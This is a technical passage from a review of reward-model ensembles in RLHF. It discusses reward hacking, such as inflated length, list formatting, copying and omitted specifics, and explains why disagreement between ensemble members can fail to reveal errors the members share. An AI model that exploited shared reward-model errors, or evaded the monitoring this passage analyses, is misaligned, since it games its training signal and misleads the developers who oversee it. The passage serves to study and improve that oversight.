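With human labels, there is no gold score for a response's true quality, so the researchers used two substitutes. One was a reward model fine-tuned from T5-XXL, a larger T5 model, on the same data as the members. Because it might share the members' errors, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model that had not been trained on the preference data. They prompted it to pick the better of two responses, showed it each pair in both orders, and took the majority of its choices.

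### Disagreement rose, but less within a backbone

During reinforcement learning on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell as optimization continued, most sharply when the KL penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs with different backbones than for pairs with the same one.

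The fall in rank correlation is better evidence for a warning signal than the rising variance Coste and colleagues saw, because a rank correlation doesn't change when all of a reward model's scores grow by the same factor or shift by the same amount. But as a policy converges, its five summaries become more alike and harder to rank consistently, so some of the fall could come from this similarity rather than from worse errors.

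Best-of-n selection shows how much overestimation can go undetected when reward models share a backbone. The researchers had one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries and the others score its choices. With 3-billion-parameter models, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The model that picked the summaries gave them an average of 2.88, while models with the same backbone gave them 2.63 and models with other backbones gave them 2.35. Even 2.35 may be too high, since all of these models learned from the same human comparisons.

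The gap between the picker's score and the other models' scores measures how much the picker overrates a response. The gap was 0.53 points when the other models had different backbones and 0.25 points, or 47% as large, when they had the same backbone. For the smallest models on TL;DR, the same-backbone gap was 27% as large. On Helpfulness, with the best of 32 responses, it was 36% as large for the smallest models and 59% for the largest. A fine-tune ensemble, whose members share a backbone, therefore still gives a weak signal of overrating, and in these experiments it exposed a larger share of the errors as the models grew.

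The models also often chose different summaries. Two 3-billion-parameter models with the same backbone picked the same summary out of 64 only 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models with different backbones. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time.

### How far the ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models and optimized against them. On TL;DR, they used the largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. The T5-XXL judge preferred that summary to one from the initial policy 90.0% of the time for a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. On Helpfulness, with the best of 32 responses, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. The fine-tune ensemble, whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed, therefore improved on the single model by less than half as much as the pretrain ensemble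 did on TL;DR, and by about 70% as much on Helpfulness.

All of these figures come from averaging the members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores, which penalizes disagreement, made little difference and often gave slightly worse results. For the largest fine-tune ensemble on Helpfulness, it lowered the win rate from 80.5% to 78.8%. It helped a little with the smallest members on TL;DR. Coste and colleagues had also found that a disagreement penalty added little in best-of-n.

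Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further, and the judge's scores began to fall. The table gives the average T5-XXL score before and after the researchers' last reduction in the KL penalty, again with plain averaging. A drop means weakening the penalty made the policy worse.

| Task and member size | KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
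| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.05 to 0.025 | 1.03 to −0.35 | 1.50 to 0.04 | 1.75 to 1.22 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.05 to 0.025 | 1.83 to 1.51 | 2.09 to 2.20 | 2.10 to 2.29 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.025 to 0.01 | 2.32 to 2.25 | 2.48 to 2.56 | 2.55 to 2.65 |
| TL;DR, 220 million | 0.03 to 0.01 | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.03 to 0.01 | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
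| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.03 to 0.01 | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

Single models overoptimized in five of the six settings, fine-tune ensembles in three, and pretrain ensembles in two, both of which used the smallest members. Sharing a backbone clearly does some harm here, but member size matters at least as much. With the largest members, the two kinds of ensemble perform almost equally well.

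The researchers used PaLM 2 as a judge only with the largest members. It still rated ensembles above single models, but it showed more overoptimization in the reinforcement-learning runs than T5-XXL did, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. T5-XXL was trained on the same human choices as the members, and Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that such judges can overestimate performance. So the rising scores in the table don't guarantee that those policies were still improving.

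### Reward hacks that no ensemble stopped

Average scores don't show what the policies had learned to do, so Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the outputs had drifted from both the initial policy and the training data. They found five, all with 770-million-parameter members. In each case the pretrain ensemble, the more diverse kind, failed to prevent the drift:

- On Helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
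- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a TL;DR summary copied from the post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries quickly became shorter.
- The XSum/NLI summaries also lost their numbers, since a summary that states fewer specifics has fewer chances to be wrong.

The biases toward length and copying can be traced to the raters, who slightly preferred longer summaries and copied text. Optimization greatly exaggerated both preferences. The bias toward lists is harder to explain, because raters showed no overall preference for them. The reward models may have acquired it in pretraining, or lists may have appeared alongside something else that raters liked. This bias isn't unique to T5. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) identifies length and bullet points as common biases of preference models.

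Adding variety helped least on XSum/NLI, where ensembles brought only a small improvement and pretrain ensembles did about as well as fine-tune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that saying less is such an easy shortcut to factuality that every reward model rewards it, whatever its seed. Similarly, in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy scored by several evaluators kept gaining reward while its accuracy on math problems declined.

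These results show that ensembles fail to *prevent* certain hacks. It is less clear whether disagreement also fails to *reveal* them, because the researchers tracked the length and format of the outputs, not the variance of the members' scores. Their evidence that members agree is mostly indirect. Policies trained separately against each member of the ensemble tended to drift the same way. The researchers also show one long-winded, unresponsive answer that every member of an ensemble scored positively.

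The share of lists rose to about half for the ensemble but for only three of its five members. The other two may have valued lists less, in which case the variance on lists could have risen. On TL;DR, the reward models' rankings drifted apart while summaries doubled in length. Members can agree that a longer summary is better and still disagree about which of five long summaries is best. Unrelated disagreements might therefore set off an alarm during a shared hack. That would be useful to a developer, but a policy that exploited only the shared error would not trigger the alarm.

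### Why ensembles miss distant errors

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the choice between two verdicts is close, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes the policy's responses into those distant regions, where all the members may extrapolate the same way.

They cite Lakshminarayanan and colleagues for this, but the main message of that paper is that ensembles do become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Later work supports the explanation better. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) trained classifiers to separate two banana-shaped clouds of points and tested them on a third cloud left out of training. A deep ensemble was uncertain along the border between the first two clouds and confident elsewhere, even far from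 all the training data.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes one way ensemble members can fail together. A network can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal features, losing the information that an input is unusual. Liu and colleagues point out that if every member does this, the ensemble is as overconfident as its members. A shared backbone makes this more likely. If the backbone gives a bloated answer almost the same features as a thorough one, every scoring layer built on it will tend to give the bloated answer a high score.

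Reward models also differ from classifiers in a way that complicates the explanation. A classifier outputs probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1, while a reward model's scores have no ceiling. Suppose three members have learned to add 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra words. Compared with the same answer without the extra words, their scores and predictions are:

| Extra words | Points added | Predicted chance of beating the shorter answer | Variance of the points |
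|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 69%, 73%, 77% | 0.027 |
| 500 | 4, 5, 6 | 98.2%, 99.3%, 99.8% | 0.67 |

The predictions converge while the variance grows 25-fold. The decision-boundary account holds for the verdicts in this example, because every member favors the longer answer more strongly as the policy goes further. Rank correlation would stay perfect. Raw variance would rise just as much if the extra words were useful, so it doesn't show whether the members are wrong. Subtracting the standard deviation wouldn't stop the policy either, because the penalized score still climbs from 0.84 to 4.18.

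Both kinds of failure come from errors that all the members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no analysis of the members' scores alone can identify such errors. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that researchers should look to methods that directly measure how far a response is from the preference data. The penalty on unusual features in a single reward model, described earlier, is one attempt to do this.

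### Why the two experiments point in different directions

Eisenstein and colleagues say their results are more negative than those of Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization. The two teams' conclusions differ more than their measurements. Both found that fine-tune ensembles beat single reward models and that disagreement among ensemble members grows during reinforcement learning. They disagree about whether anything important remains unsolved, and three differences in design could explain why.

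The labels are probably the most important. Coste and colleagues used a gold model's labels, and if that model favors long answers, no experiment that relies on it can expose length as a hack. They also simulated label noise with random flips, which leave no consistent pattern for a policy to exploit, whereas human raters can err repeatedly in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they replaced a judge trained on the ensemble members' own data with one that wasn't.

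Each team's choice of backbones affected what it could notice. Coste and colleagues used one Pythia backbone at each size, so they could compare a fine-tune ensemble only with its own members. Fine-tune ensembles did well in that comparison, both in their experiments and in the T5 experiments, where the shortcomings became visible only next to a pretrain ensemble. This explains why Coste and colleagues missed the drawbacks of a shared backbone, but not why they saw so little overoptimization.

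Training length could explain some of that. For each strength of the KL penalty, Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, compared with 3,000 in most of the Pythia experiments. They object to taking results from a run in progress, as Coste and colleagues did, because a policy with the same KL might have reached a higher reward with more training. Longer training also gives the policy more time to find a hack that every member rewards. However, steps in the two systems aren't equivalent, and in the one experiment that Coste and colleagues extended to 10,000 steps, the gold score stayed close to its best.

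In best-of-n, by contrast, Coste and colleagues optimized harder, going up to 8.4 nats, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 64, or about 3.2 nats. Weak optimization therefore can't explain why Coste and colleagues got the more optimistic best-of-n result, and the labels are the likelier reason. This is an inference, because neither team varied the labels while keeping the backbones and the training length fixed. An experiment that did so would need human judgements of the final responses as well as human labels for training, or the judge could again share the members' mistakes.

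## What disagreement can and cannot measure: the mathematics

How much disagreement can reveal depends on how much of their error the members share, and a few lines of algebra make this exact.

### Shared and private error

Suppose J reward models score the same response on a common scale, after the developer has removed the constants that vary from prompt to prompt. Write the score of member j as

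r_j = q + c + u_j.

Here q is the response's true quality, c is the shared error and u_j is the private error of member j. For example, c includes a bias toward long answers that every member inherited from the backbone, while u_j includes any error caused by member j's random seed.

Assume for now that both kinds of error average zero over the responses in question, that the private errors are independent of each other and of the shared error c, and that every member's total error, c + u_j, has the same variance s². If any two members' total errors have correlation ρ, the shared error has variance ρs² and each private error has variance (1 − ρ)s².

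The error of the mean score is c plus the average of the private errors. Averaging leaves c untouched and divides the variance of the private errors by J, so the error variance of the mean is

v = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/J = s²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

For disagreement, subtract the mean score from each member's score. Both q and c cancel, which leaves u_j minus the average private error. The expected spread of J independent values around their own average is (J − 1)/J times their variance, so

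expected disagreement = s²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For five members with s² = 1 and nearly independent errors (ρ = 0.1), the mean has an error variance of 0.28 and the expected disagreement is 0.72. If the members share most of their error (ρ = 0.8), the error variance of the mean rises to 0.84 and the expected disagreement falls to 0.16. The second ensemble's mean score has three times the error variance, but its members disagree less than a quarter as much, so a developer who compared the two ensembles by disagreement would trust the less accurate one.

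In both cases the two figures add up to 1, which is s². This follows from an old result about averages: the squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1995, and *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) gives it in a form that holds for each response, without any assumption about probabilities. Disagreement is therefore the part of the members' error that averaging removes, so a developer who optimizes against the mean score and monitors disagreement is measuring error that is no longer in that score.

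Ueda and Nakano's 1996 formula, given in *DICE* (2021), drops the assumption that errors average zero. It includes the square of the members' average bias in the error of the mean. Adding members doesn't shrink that term, and a bias common to all of them doesn't affect their disagreement.

### The effective number of members

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many fully independent members would give a mean with the same error variance. J independent members would give s²/J, so the effective number is

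J_eff = s²/v = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

For the five members above, J_eff is 3.6 when ρ = 0.1 and 1.2 when ρ = 0.8. Adding members helps less and less because J_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 when ρ = 0.8.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula, which comes from survey sampling, to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. These were prompted judges choosing labels, not reward models giving scores, but a test on pairwise preferences gave a similar effective number of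 judges, 2.0.

The average correlation ρ doesn't determine how often every member fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves this with groups of three models. For illustration, suppose each of three models is wrong 20% of the time and any two are wrong together 5% of the time. All three might never be wrong together, in which case exactly two fail on 15% of items and exactly one fails on 30%. Or all three might fail together on 5% of items, in which case exactly one fails on another 45% and exactly two never do. The error rates and correlations are identical in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to a developer worried about a hack that every member rewards.

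### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

A developer needs ρ to use these formulas but can't determine it from the members' scores. Two members may give similar scores because they share an error or because they are both right.

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a proof in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026. Choose any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Now imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + h and the shared error is c − h. In that world, member j's score is

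(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j = r_j.

Every member gives every response exactly the score it gave before. The variance of the scores is therefore the same, and so are their ranks, their correlations and their course over a training run. The error of the mean score, however, has changed by h. Since the scores are identical in both worlds, nothing that a developer computes from them can tell which world is the real one. (The condition that h averages zero only keeps the errors centred, as the model assumes.)

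Suppose all five members give a padded answer 3 points and a concise one 1 point. Their disagreement is zero whether the padded answer really is better by 2 points or the two are equally good and all five members overrate padding.

The same argument applies to the text of the responses, their length and the KL divergence. Moving h from error to quality changes none of them, so they can't prove that a shared error exists. They are evidence of one only if we assume something about how they relate to quality, such as that an answer twice as long is rarely twice as good. The methods that penalize unusual responses likewise assume that such responses are riskier.

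In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On inspection, four of the six were genuine shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all four models had applied. On a chemistry problem about enthalpy, for instance, the same modelling assumption led them all to the same wrong number. A check based on agreement misses these four errors. They make up only 2% of the questions, and the panel was never unanimously wrong on 530 math problems. Unlike a fixed test set, though, training rewards a policy for finding such cases.

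#### Adding assumptions

One way round the limit is to assume something about how quality affects the scores. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model the scores of a panel of judges as depending on a few hidden factors: quality and confounders such as verbosity. Under further conditions on how the factors and judges relate, they prove that the factors can be recovered from the scores without any correct answers. However, the recovered factors are unlabeled, so identifying quality takes a further step. For continuous scores, the default is to pick the factor behind the strongest shared variation, and they suggest using a small set of human ratings where that choice looks doubtful.

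CARE reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. We can reasonably expect quality to be the strongest influence on the scores on a fixed benchmark, where answers range from terrible to excellent, but this is much less reasonable late in a training run. If a policy has learned to exploit length, length may well be the strongest shared influence, and CARE would then label it as quality. In a small comparison on math problems in Afrin and Shihab's preprint, CARE picked a correct answer 9.2% of the time and the plain mean 10.0%, a difference well within the noise.

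### How far search can exploit the error

Errors in the mean score do damage once a developer selects for high scores. Suppose the policy generates K candidate responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest mean score (best-of-n with n = K). Let z₁ to z_K be the errors of the mean score on the K candidates. The selected response can't be overrated by more than the largest of these errors, so a bound on the expected maximum error also bounds the expected overrating.

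Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution of variance v. Formally, the average of e^(λz) is at most e^(λ²v/2) for every λ. For any positive λ, then,

e^(λ · E[max z]) ≤ E[e^(λ · max z)] ≤ Σ E[e^(λ·z_k)] ≤ K · e^(λ²v/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of K positive terms by their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max z] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals

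√(2v · log K).

At K = 32 (about 2.5 nats), the bound is 1.4 points for the ensemble with ρ = 0.1 and 2.4 points for the one with ρ = 0.8. The same reasoning gives a bound twice as large on how much worse the selected response can be than the best of the K candidates. Neither bound requires the candidates to be independent of each other.

The bound grows slowly with K. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 squares K, which raises the bound by only 41%. For large K, log K is roughly the KL plus 1, so the bound grows about as fast as √KL, the same rate at which Gao and colleagues saw the proxy score increase.

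How loose is it? If quality and errors are all normally distributed and independent, the exact answer is easy to compute. Let quality have a variance of 1, like each member's error. The best of 32 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the average, so a perfect judge would pick a response with a quality of 2.07. The two ensembles do this:

| Best of 32, five members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.8 |
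|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the selected response | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Its true quality | 1.83 | 1.53 |
| Overrating | 0.51 | 1.28 |
| Bound on overrating | 1.39 | 2.41 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The ensemble with ρ = 0.8 selects the worse response. It looks better to the developer, who sees only the first and last rows, because that response has a higher score and less disagreement.

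Afrin and Shihab ran simulations of this kind for 120 combinations of J, K and ρ, with 50,000 simulated prompts each. The average overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average largest error never exceeded 79% of its bound. They drew the errors from the distribution the theory assumes, so these simulations check the algebra and the code but not whether the errors of real reward models follow that distribution.

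#### Disagreement as the search gets harder

The expected disagreement in the table would be the same for K = 2 or K = 1,000,000. When errors are normal with equal variances and correlations, the average of the private errors is statistically independent of their spread. Selection acts on the mean score, so it favours responses with high quality, high shared error or high average private error, none of which affects the spread. In this model, an alarm based on disagreement would never go off, however hard the developer optimized and however far the ensemble overrated the result.

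Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both saw disagreement in real ensembles grow during reinforcement learning, which the simple model can't explain. The obvious candidate explanation is that errors are larger on some responses than on others.

Afrin and Shihab's abstract refers to limits of disagreement as a diagnostic when the search gets harder, but their appendices don't chart disagreement against K. The values for each K are in the released data files. The appendices do report how the error grew. In one test, two reward models scored responses from a language model with 360 million parameters, and a stronger reward model outside the ensemble stood in for true quality. The largest error of the mean score, averaged over 120 prompts, rose from 0.17 at K = 2 to 1.02 at K = 32. The appendices give only one figure for disagreement, 0.176, compared with the 0.147 predicted by the equal-variance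 formula. The two values are fairly close for a two-parameter fit, but a single figure can't show how disagreement changes with K.

### Where the bound stops holding

The bound requires errors that average zero over the responses the policy produces, and training can break this condition. Suppose the members all overrate long answers. Over the initial policy's responses, some long and some short, the error can still average zero. After PPO has made every answer long, the members might overrate the typical response by 3 points. This 3-point error is in addition to any error the bound allows.

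Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the error on each new candidate averages zero given everything that came before. They acknowledge that repeated policy training can break this condition. The bound is a reasonable guide for best-of-n with an unchanging policy, but it offers no guarantee for reinforcement learning, where overoptimization is hardest to control.

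It also needs the error to have thin tails, which a variance estimate can't establish. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the tails are heavy, so that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy in KL and being no better in quality. The policy does this by producing a response with an enormous reward t about 1/t of the time. That adds about 1 point to the average reward, and the KL it adds shrinks towards zero as t grows. The disagreement would be conspicuous if only one ensemble member gave the enormous reward, because variance squares the error, but there would be none if all the members gave it.

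The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have thin-tailed scores. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have moved a policy more than 13 nats from its starting point and raised its average score by less than 0.03 points. Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the evidence comes from only two reward models.

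Kwa and colleagues also generalize the earlier point that independent, normally distributed noise can't reverse the rise in the gold score. If errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. Since the gold score does fall in experiments, at least one of these conditions must not hold, and Kwa and colleagues say independence seems to be violated in practice. This matters for an alarm because v and ρ describe how much the ensemble overrates a response but don't determine where the gold peak lies.

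### Measuring the shared error with outside judges

If the scores can't reveal a shared error, the developer has to bring in evidence about quality from outside the ensemble. The usual choice is a single stronger judge, and this introduces an error of its own. Let the judge's score be g = q + η, where η is the judge's mistake. Measured against this judge, member j's error comes out as

r_j − g = c + u_j − η.

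The mistake η enters every member's measured error in the same way, exactly as a shared error would. If η is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², the measured error variance of the mean is v + τ². Disagreement doesn't change. With τ² = 0.56, the ensemble with ρ = 0.1 would appear to have an error variance of 0.28 + 0.56 = 0.84, the true value for the ensemble with ρ = 0.8. (Afrin and Shihab's own estimate that a mixed panel of four reward models is worth about 1.5 members relied on one outside judge, so it may be too low for this reason.)

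Two outside judges solve the problem if their mistakes are independent. Write z for the error of the mean score, and η₁ and η₂ for the two judges' mistakes. Multiply the error measured against one judge by the error measured against the other:

E[(z − η₁)(z − η₂)] = E[z²] − E[zη₂] − E[zη₁] + E[η₁η₂] = v.

The last three terms vanish because mistakes that average zero and are unrelated to each other have an average product of zero. In a simulation with a true v of 0.625, the estimate from one judge rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as τ² rose from 0 to 1, while the estimate from two judges stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

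The method depends on this independence, which is doubtful for language models. If both outside judges overrate long answers by the same amount as the ensemble, that error cancels in both z − η₁ and z − η₂, and the method misses it. If the judges share an error with each other but not with the ensemble, the method falsely detects a shared error in the ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both scores were true quality plus independent noise, we would not expect a negative correlation. The assumptions behind the correction therefore look wrong on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a reward model.

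#### A certificate on real data

The preprint also turns the two-judge estimate into a certificate, an upper limit on overrating that holds with a stated probability even if the errors aren't normally distributed. Afrin and Shihab tested it on 80 math problems with two responses to each. Checking the final answer served as a judge that makes no mistakes, and an outside reward model was the second judge.

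The estimated error variances were small, with a median of 0.017, but with 80 pairs the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, some 36 times as large. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and K, the certificate was therefore the largest value that the scale permits, which is valid but rules nothing out. Reducing the allowance to the size of the median estimate would take around 100,000 pairs, as many as the gold model labelled for Gao and colleagues' original experiment. The certificate would also cover only responses like those in the sample, so a developer would need a new one as the policy changed.

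All of this comes from one recent preprint. The largest language model used to generate responses had 1.5 billion parameters, and the model used for the certificate solved only 3% of the problems it attempted. The algebra doesn't depend on model size, so the identification limit also applies to larger models, but the measured values of v and ρ may be quite different for the large models that developers now train.

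### What a rise in disagreement can still tell

The identification limit rules out a guarantee. It allows for any error h, including errors no reward model would make, and it leaves open whether disagreement and shared error tend to grow together in practice. If they do, a rise in disagreement is useful evidence of growing shared error, although shared error can still be large when disagreement is low.

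Suppose that errors of both kinds grow as the policy moves away from the comparison data, so that s² increases while ρ stays the same. Since v and the expected disagreement are both proportional to s², a threefold rise in expected disagreement then means a threefold rise in v, whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.8. So disagreement could track risk during one run even though its level is useless for comparing two ensembles. An alarm set relative to the starting level, as suggested earlier for noisy labels, would make sense here too.

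But ρ may change. Suppose the policy finds a flaw that all five members share, and s² rises from 1 to 3.6 while ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.75. Expected disagreement stays at 0.72, but v rises from 0.28 to 2.88, an increase of about tenfold that the developer cannot see. If ρ rose slightly more, disagreement would fall.

Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that disagreement is often informative even when members share much of their error. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct. The majority's overall accuracy was 72.0%, so it was correct on only about 63% of the items where the judges disagreed. Unanimity was still evidence of correctness, though much weaker than it would have been from nine independent judges, who would almost never be unanimously wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they still disagreed on 22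 of those because there were two wrong labels to choose from.

*Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that stand in for human users. The models shared 58% of their error variance, but disagreement among them still separated invalid from valid estimates of differences with an AUC of 0.87. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one, so guessing would give 0.5.) For estimates of absolute levels, the AUC was 0.16 lower. This fits the algebra, because subtracting one estimate from another cancels any error that is both shared and constant, leaving a larger proportion of error that is private to each model. About 65% of the shared part was constant across countries, so much of it could cancel.

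The same cancellation only partly helps reward models, because comparing two responses to one prompt doesn't remove errors that depend on the response, such as a bonus for length. Both studies also used fixed sets of questions and didn't optimize a policy against the panel, so nothing pushed ρ upwards. To find out how ρ behaves during training, researchers need to record disagreement and independently measure quality at the same points in training runs.

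## Whether disagreement rises before gold reward falls

A useful warning comes before gold reward peaks, but not so early that developers give up most of the improvement if they stop training then. Disagreement usually rose in the overoptimized runs where researchers recorded it. Those studies weren't designed to measure timing, so they only partly show whether disagreement rises before gold reward falls.

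### What a test would need

Suppose a developer stops training once average disagreement passes a threshold. To test that rule, researchers have to choose the threshold before they see the test runs. Otherwise, for any rising curve, they could pick the value it had just before gold reward peaked, and the rule would look perfect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* similarly states that, in experiments that use disagreement to select training data, researchers should fix their stopping rules without looking at the final outcomes.

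The researchers would then measure disagreement and gold score at the same checkpoints and compute, for each run,

lead = d(gold peak) − d(alarm),

where d is the amount of optimization, in training steps or √KL. The spacing of the checkpoints limits the precision. Eisenstein and colleagues measured rank agreement every 2,000 steps, which is too coarse to detect a lead of 500. A long lead isn't automatically good either, since an alarm that always goes off at step 1 has the longest lead possible. The test should therefore also report how much of the peak gold score the policy has reached when the alarm sounds.

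The test should include some runs that never overoptimize, because only in those is an alarm clearly false. A strong KL penalty makes such runs easy to produce. Scoring more prompts doesn't replace doing more runs. With 10,000 prompts, one run gives a precise disagreement curve but only one measurement of the time between the rise in disagreement and the fall in gold reward. If three runs without overoptimization produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). If 30 such runs produce none, the upper limit drops to about 10%.

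Finally, disagreement has to give a better warning than KL divergence, average proxy score and response length, which are all available without training a second reward model.

### A toy case

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A policy learns to write longer and longer answers, and L is their length in arbitrary units. The gold score is L − L²/4, which peaks at L = 2 with a value of 1 and is back to zero at L = 4. Three reward models each multiply L by a slope, and the alarm sounds when the standard deviation of their scores reaches 0.3. (As in the variance formula given earlier, the squared deviations are divided by the number of members.)

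| Members' scores | Standard deviation | Alarm at | Lead | Gold score at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9L, 1.0L, 1.1L | 0.082L | L = 3.67 | −1.67 | 30% of peak |
| 0.7L, 1.0L, 1.3L | 0.245L | L = 1.22 | +0.78 | 85% of peak |

When the slopes are similar, the alarm comes only after the gold score has lost 70% of its peak value, but it comes early enough when they vary more. In both cases the standard deviation is a straight line through L = 2, so nothing on the curve marks the gold score's peak.

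The identification limit also applies to timing, because the slopes determine when the alarm sounds, while the judge's tolerance for length independently determines where the gold score peaks. If the judge is more tolerant, so that the gold score is L − L²/8, the peak moves to L = 4. The members' scores don't change, so the first ensemble's alarm still sounds at 3.67. It now has a positive lead and stops the policy at 99% of the peak gold score.

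Setting the threshold relative to the starting standard deviation corrects for the ensembles' different slopes. If the policy starts at L = 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the standard deviation has tripled, it sounds at L = 1.5 for both ensembles. But if the policy starts at L = 1, the alarm doesn't sound until L = 3, well past the peak.

Disagreement works better as a warning if one member has learned that length stops helping. If two members score L and the third matches the gold score exactly, the standard deviation is 0.118L². The alarm then triggers at L = 1.60, and the policy stops at 96% of the peak gold score. This works because the disagreement is proportional to the actual overrating, L²/4. An early warning therefore depends on some members having learned limits that the others missed, and fine-tuning with different seeds may or may not produce such members.

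### Lining up the Pythia curves

Coste and colleagues plotted gold score against KL, mostly cutting the curves off at 150 nats. Their separate figures for variance cover only the start and end of training, so they don't show when variance rose.

The settings don't match well either. The main PPO comparison uses the KL penalty that gave each method its best final gold score. For mean optimization on noisy labels that was 0.1, but the only penalty mentioned for the variance results is 0.01. Choosing the best penalty also favours runs in which the gold score falls little or not at all, and those runs can't show whether disagreement rises before a fall.

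The gold curves without a KL penalty are a better match. In those curves, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Yet when Coste and colleagues penalized variance, the variance rose by only about 20% on noisy labels, compared with 2.5-fold under mean optimization. An alarm set at twice the starting variance would have gone off under mean optimization but not under the variance penalty, even though some overoptimization remained.

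Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the remaining overoptimization but lowered the final variance only slightly. If that slight reduction applies to the variance-penalized runs, a variance threshold separating runs that overoptimized from runs that didn't would have to fall within a very narrow range. This comparison is rough because the variance figure used a penalty weight of 0.1 and the win rates used 0.5, so the curves may come from different runs.

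### Disagreement and gold score on one axis

Zhang, Ton and colleagues plotted gold score, proxy score and uncertainty against the same training steps in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). Their gold models had 13 billion parameters, and their proxies and policies had 7 billion. The tasks were assistant dialogue, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and TL;DR summarization. They mislabelled 30% of the preference pairs at random and ran PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to provoke the most severe overoptimization. On both tasks, the gold score rose and then declined while the proxy score kept climbing.

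The researchers saved responses every 10 steps and applied three measures of uncertainty to them. Two were ensembles, one of three 7-billion-parameter reward models and one of three 3-billion-parameter models. The third needs only the proxy itself:

U(x, y) = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e).

e is the list of last-layer features from which the reward model computes its score, M summarizes those features over all the preference data, and b is a constant. U is large when a response's features point in a direction that the preference data hardly cover. Zhang and colleagues prove that U bounds the reward model's error up to an additive constant, with a chosen probability, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

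They then computed how strongly each measure correlated with the gap between proxy and gold score:

| Measure | Assistant dialogues | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Three 7-billion-parameter members | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter members | 0.787 | −0.594 |
| Last layer of one reward model | 0.984 | 0.994 |

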